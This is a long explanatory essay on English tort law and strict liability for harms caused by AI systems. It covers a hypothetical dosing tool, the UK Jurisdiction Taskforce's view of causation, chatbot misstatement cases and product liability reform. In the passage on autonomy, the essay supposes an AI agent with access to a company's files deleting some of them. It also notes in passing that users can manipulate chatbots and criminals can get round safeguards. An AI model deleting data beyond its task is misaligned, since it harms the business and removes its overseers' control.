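Nobody in the dosing example meant any harm. For cases where a criminal misuses an AI system, the taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows its products may be used in crimes but is not generally liable for them. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation, the legal link between the developer's conduct and the injury.

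The taskforce allows for exceptions. A developer might be liable if its AI was "obviously dangerous" and lacked suitable safeguards, or if it could and should have prevented the misuse but did not. It might also be responsible for creating a "source of danger" if it released a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain types of harm. The taskforce calls this last possibility "not impossible" but expects such cases to be rare. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability to arise.

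The idea of liability for creating a danger is much older than *Donoghue*. Lord Atkin and Lord Macmillan both discussed *Dixon v Bell* (1816), in which a man sent a girl of thirteen or fourteen to fetch his loaded gun. She pointed it at a small boy and pulled the trigger, and the court held the gun's owner liable because he should have made it safe. The taskforce also draws a comparison with children, noting that a child's limited independence does not usually break the chain of causation and suggesting that an AI acting autonomously may be similar. This helps to explain why the taskforce is much more willing to hold developers liable for what an AI does by itself than for what a criminal does with it.

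A more recent case is *Begum v Maran* (2021), brought by the widow of a man who died while breaking up a ship in Bangladesh. A&O Shearman describes the defendant as a shipbroker that sold the ship for scrap, knowing it was likely to end up in yards with dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal held only that the company arguably owed a duty because it had created a source of danger. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the company was said to have known where this ship was likely to go and what made the work there dangerous, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually knows only that some customer will misuse it. *Begum* would be more useful against a developer that had been warned about a particular user, as the Tumbler Ridge families allege OpenAI was.

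A&O Shearman doubts the knife comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. Security agencies have suggested that some new models could massively increase cybersecurity threats. A developer can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and can block a user if it hosts the model itself, whereas a manufacturer cannot build such safeguards into a kitchen knife.

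Those are good reasons to demand more care, but a claimant must still show that the developer owed that care to her. A&O Shearman adds that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people, and that most established developers have extensive safeguards that may meet the required standard anyway. If courts took that reluctance too far, a developer would be safer from claims the more people it endangered. They could avoid this by relying on Lord Atkin's remark that more people may be owed care when a thing is dangerous. The knife comparison is weakest when a developer knows its model can do exceptional harm and releases it without the safeguards its competitors use.

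### Harm done by words

Much of what AI systems produce is advice or information, and when it is wrong people often lose only money. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer whose AI system badly underestimates demand for a best-selling product before Christmas. The retailer loses millions in sales, and its shareholders allege that it misinformed the market. This is pure economic loss, which Lord Atkin's rule does not cover. Courts are wary of allowing claims for it partly because any number of people can rely on one careless statement, as investors might have done with the accounts in *Caparo*.

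*Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) provides the main way around this obstacle. An advertising agency asked whether a client could pay its debts, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The client then failed and the agency lost money. The House of Lords held that someone who assumes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The bank was not liable because its disclaimer showed it had assumed no responsibility.

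A chatbot's statements are hard to attribute, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot assume responsibility for anything. The taskforce thinks the developer of a model or an application is unlikely to count as making a statement to the chatbot's users. A court is more likely to attribute the statement to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, such as a shop that uses one for customer service. That business invites customers to rely on the answers, while the model's developer may not know the conversation took place.

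A Canadian tribunal reached this result in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026) quotes the tribunal's view that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". Jasper Wong notes in the legal magazine *Counsel* that the tribunal found a duty of care without citing further authority. The decision is therefore a modest precedent, and it concerned the company that deployed the chatbot, not whoever supplied the technology.

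Some model developers also offer chatbots to the public. Wong argues that a company that markets its chatbot as an intelligent assistant may owe users a duty for negligent misstatements, and that the scope of that duty should depend largely on what the company says the chatbot can do. He adds that a general disclaimer should not always defeat the claim, because it would be odd if a person who gave detailed medical or legal advice for a fee could reduce her duty to nothing with one. But users can manipulate chatbots into giving answers their providers never intended, so Wong would not treat every answer as defining what the provider has promised.

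None of this bars the child's claim in the dosing example. The tool harmed her through a written recommendation, but because her injury was physical, she does not need to show that anyone assumed responsibility for the words.

### The company in the middle

If the duty usually stops short of the model developer, the application developer is in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". Its customers may sue it, while its contract with the model developer may limit or exclude what it can recover for the same fault. The application developer would want a warranty (a promise about how the model performs) and an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses). A small company may have little power to get either from a large AI developer.

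Suppose the injured child wins £2 million from the company that made the dosing tool, and the company's contract with the model developer caps compensation at £100,000. The cap does not bind the child, who never agreed to it. But it may leave the company to pay the other £1.9 million itself. The contract may also prevent the company from claiming a contribution from the model developer under the 1978 Act.

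An NHS patient could at least sue the trust, but someone injured by a health app she downloaded herself might win a claim against a small company that cannot pay the damages.

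## The case for strict liability instead of negligence

Even if a court held that the model developer owed the injured child in the dosing example a duty of care, she would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury. Some lawyers and campaigners expect claimants to fail at this stage so often that extending the manufacturer's duty would achieve little. They prefer strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. A claimant would still have to show that the AI system harmed her, and usually that it was defective.

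### What Donoghue had to prove

In his House of Lords speech, Lord Macmillan said that Donoghue had to prove both the defect and Stevenson's carelessness. He said there was "no presumption of negligence" and no room for *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. At trial, Donoghue would have needed evidence about how Stevenson washed and stored his bottles in the summer of 1928.

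Three years later the Privy Council made this much easier in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills*, a case about woollen underwear. The manufacturer had shown that its process was sound, and one of the Australian judges who ruled in its favour thought this was a complete answer to the claim. The Privy Council disagreed, reasoning that the process was supposed to be foolproof, so if too much of the chemical stayed in the wool, somebody must have made a mistake. Dr Grant did not have to say who made the mistake or how.

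In Grant v Australian Knitting Mills, Grant's lawyers also argued that the manufacturer had a duty to make its underwear safe, which would have been close to strict liability. The Privy Council kept to a duty of reasonable care, but in a case like his the difference is small. Even so, Grant needed 35 days of hearings in three courts to win his claim.

### A model built as designed

The reasoning in *Grant* works well for production faults, where one item differs from what the maker meant to produce. A snail in a bottle is a production fault, and an AI system has one if, for example, its developer installs the wrong version of a model at one hospital. But many harmful outputs come from a model that is exactly what its developer set out to build. If such a model is defective, the fault is in its design, and a court can infer much less from the injury alone because even a carefully trained model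 makes some mistakes.

In the dosing example, nobody programmed the model to confuse pounds with kilograms. It may have learned to do so from records that used both units. The child's lawyers would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done to prevent this, such as cleaning the training data or adding a check for implausible weights. The developer could reply that it had tested the model as thoroughly as its competitors tested theirs. The court would then have to decide how much testing was enough, which is harder than recognising that a snail in a bottle of ginger beer is a defect.

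Most of the evidence would be in the developer's files. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to consider early whether they can preserve audit logs, testing records and model cards (documents describing a model and its limits). English courts can order a defendant to disclose documents, but the claimant must still pay experts to interpret them. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, adds that contractual limits on liability help to distance the companies that create AI products from the harm and to obscure where a problem began.

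The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, recommends strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI systems in its *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022). It points out that under negligence, judges decide how much care is enough, although they probably know less about AI than its developers do. This argument is not strong by itself, because judges also lack expertise in surgery and bridge-building and rely on expert witnesses in those cases. It is stronger where the technology changes so quickly that the experts have no settled practice to describe.

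### How negligence could adapt

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce believes existing law can cope with most of these difficulties. One of its suggestions draws on *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), in which a man who had worked on the company's ships lost some of his hearing, and the company had failed to measure the noise. Missing evidence usually hurts the claimant, as the New Law Journal explains, but here it was missing because of the defendant's breach of duty. The Court of Appeal therefore read the claimant's evidence generously and the company's critically. According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks a court might do the same if an application developer failed to record inputs that it should have recorded.

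*Keefe* would help a claimant if the developer kept poor records, but not if it kept every record it should have and those records still did not explain the output.

The claimant would often not need an explanation, because experts could rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards, as A&O Shearman describes. Suppose the dosing model, given the child's record, recommends the wrong dose in 10 runs out of 100, but in only two with a check that the developer carelessly left out. The check prevents eight out of every ten errors, so it would probably have saved her.

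More generally, if the error rate is *p* without a precaution and *q* with it, the precaution prevents a proportion 1 − *q*/*p* of the errors, assuming it causes no new ones. A claimant must normally show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented her injury. If these figures are her only evidence, she can show this only if *q* is less than half of *p*. She would therefore fail if the precaution would have cut the errors from ten to six, even though the developer's carelessness would account for four injuries in every ten.

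Experiments also require the version of the model that caused the harm, which the developer may have replaced before the trial. Even if they show that a precaution would have worked, they don't show that a reasonable developer would have taken it.

The House of Lords relaxed the ordinary rule on causation in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos was responsible, so the Lords held that an employer could be liable if its breach had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that a court might reason similarly where nobody can establish what an opaque AI system would otherwise have done. But A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, although some people argue that they should.

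The taskforce's final statement also discusses material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that this principle can apply where several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, even though no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The principle might help the injured child if the model developer, the application developer and the hospital had all been careless.

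A claimant can use *Fairchild* or material contribution to establish causation only against a defendant that has breached its duty, and with a design fault the breach may be the hardest thing to prove. The Law Gazette reported one view that the causation gap is more theoretical than real, because courts found ways to deal with mesothelioma claims. That may be right about causation, but the claimant would still have to prove breach.

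### When an AI acts by itself

The developer of an autonomous agent might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, as a criminal's decision often does in cases of misuse. The taskforce's comparison with a child is meant to answer that argument, and Mandagere notes that the comparison holds even when the child acts deliberately. But under English law, parents are not automatically liable for what their children do, and the victim has to prove that a parent was careless. The comparison therefore removes one defence without making carelessness easier to prove.

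Two law firms' summaries of the taskforce's view of autonomy seem to conflict. Pinsent Masons reports that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous systems liable unless the law develops.

The taskforce calls liability "highly likely", but not for acts of an unforeseeable kind. It says much will depend on the AI's capabilities, its level of autonomy and how closely people supervised it or should have done. Under this wording, greater autonomy helps the claimant by removing the human whose decision might have broken the chain of causation, but it also helps the developer, because a more autonomous system may be harder to predict. Pinsent Masons' summary therefore goes a little further than the passage it quotes.

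Whether an act was foreseeable depends a lot on how broadly a court defines the "kind" of act. A developer can foresee that an agent with access to a company's files might delete some of them, even if it could not have predicted the agent's reason. English courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it happened, which should favour claimants.

Another possibility is to treat the agent like an employee. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it supervised them carefully. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), which examines American law, suggests that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents acting for their designers or users. The UK taskforce rejects this extension for England. As Mishcon de Reya explains, a party can be liable in this way only for another legal person that is itself liable, and an AI is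 not a legal person.

### Liability for defective products

The United Kingdom already has a form of strict liability for products. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person can claim for injury and some property damage caused by a defective product without proving fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, however carefully it was made.

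The taskforce thinks the Act will generally apply to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The injured child could probably claim under the Act if the faulty dosing model ran inside an infusion pump, but probably not if the hospital bought the same model as software for its computers. This distinction is difficult to defend, since the mistake and the injury would be the same. If nobody was at fault in the software case, the taskforce concludes that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", as Freshfields quotes it, so the child would bear the loss.

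The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing product liability. Its discussion paper on AI said that this project would partly consider AI (Law Commission, 2025), and the public consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The provisional proposals, listed in the Commission's *Product liability*, would treat software and AI systems as products however the customer receives them. They would also clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, which matters for retrained models, and create a framework for compensating psychiatric harm.

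The proposal that most directly addresses the problem of proof is a rebuttable presumption of defect. In cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, a court would presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. English claimants cannot rely on any of these proposals yet, because the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027 and Parliament would then have to change the law.

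The European Union has gone further with Directive 2024/2853, which expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. CMS's *Product Liability reform* lists presumptions of liability and rules on disclosing evidence among the EU's changes. A court can presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it may not help someone harmed by a model that its developer gave away.

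CMS also reports that Northern Ireland will transpose the directive by 9 December 2026. A patient in Belfast may therefore soon have a claim that a patient in London lacks. The EU dropped its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on fault. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive executive summary* had warned that AI systems could make it difficult or impossible for victims to gather evidence for such claims.

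Treating software as a product does not settle what counts as a defect. *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article in which Mindy Duffourc argues that AI products exhibit "behavior", while the usual test is for a fixed condition. The law can hold people to standards of behaviour, but not products. This matters little for the dosing tool, since everybody is entitled to expect a medical tool to distinguish pounds from kilograms. It matters more for a tool that misses one tumour in a hundred. To decide whether that tool is defective, a court might compare it with radiologists or rival tools, and much of the argument about reasonable design would return.

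### Liability without a defect

Some lawyers think that American courts or legislatures could treat the development of powerful AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable even if their product was not defective. American law already imposes strict liability for such activities, which are unusual and create a high risk even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is a standard example.

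The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in Noema that negligence law demands too little of AI developers. They are liable only if they neglect well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. A developer that does all the standard safety training and testing will probably escape liability when a criminal gets round its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

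The best argument for strict liability is that it gives developers a reason to invent new safeguards, which does not depend on claimants having difficulty finding evidence. Under negligence, a developer has little legal reason to invent a safeguard that nobody else uses, since a court is unlikely to blame it for not having one. A court can in principle find a whole industry's practice careless, but a claimant would struggle to prove that every major developer was doing too little. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the injuries whether or not it was careless, so it gains from any new safeguard that costs less than the injuries it prevents.

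English judges are unlikely to introduce strict liability of this kind themselves. In *Read v Lyons* (1946), an exploding shell injured an inspector inside a munitions factory, and the House of Lords refused to hold the factory's operator liable without proof of negligence. If making high explosives did not justify strict liability, training an AI model probably will not either, unless Parliament decides that it should.

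### The case against strict liability

Some scholars think that negligence suits AI better than its critics think. Ramakrishnan defends negligence for foundation models, with qualifications, partly because it is the common law's most general and flexible cause of action. These models can work as speakers, tools and agents, and a rule designed for defective tools may fit speakers and agents badly. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) similarly argues that courts have long balanced consumer safety against support for new industries, and that nobody has shown they cannot do so for AI.

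Strict liability could also discourage the use of AI that makes people safer. Suppose careful radiologists working alone miss 30 tumours in every 10,000 scans, and a new tool cuts the number to ten. Under negligence, nobody pays for the 30, because nobody was careless. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the ten patients whose tumours its tool missed, and it would raise its price to cover the expense. Some hospitals might then not buy the tool, and their radiologists would miss more tumours.

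Requiring a defect reduces this danger, because a court could decide that a tool that outperforms careful radiologists is as safe as people are entitled to expect. But the ten patients would then receive nothing, just as under negligence. Compensating all of them would add a cost to the safer tool that the less safe alternative does not bear, unless the public paid.

The cost would probably fall hardest on small application developers, which are less able than large AI companies to absorb a big claim. They would need insurance, and the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) recognises that insurers need a workable regime to price the risks of new technology. Freshfields reports that the Commission has also agreed to consider how to promote innovation.

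Strict liability for products also has limits. Under the 1987 Act, a producer has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have let a producer of such goods discover the defect. A component maker has a defence if the defect was wholly due to the design of the finished product. The Law Commission would keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. These defences make the regime more affordable for developers, but they also bring back some of the arguments about what a developer could have known and who was responsible for the design.

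Many of the harms people fear from AI would fall outside these product regimes anyway. A retailer that loses sales because of a bad forecast suffers pure economic loss, which neither the 1987 Act nor the EU directive covers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses AI used to profile prisoners and to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee complains that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers. But a worker whom an AI system wrongly flags has usually suffered no physical injury or property damage, so a wider definition of "product" would not help her.

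The law leaves a similar gap for cyberattacks. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government promised in its October budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable when insecure technology leads to a breach. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion, by one estimate. Businesses bear most losses of that sort, and the 1987 Act would not compensate them even if it covered software.
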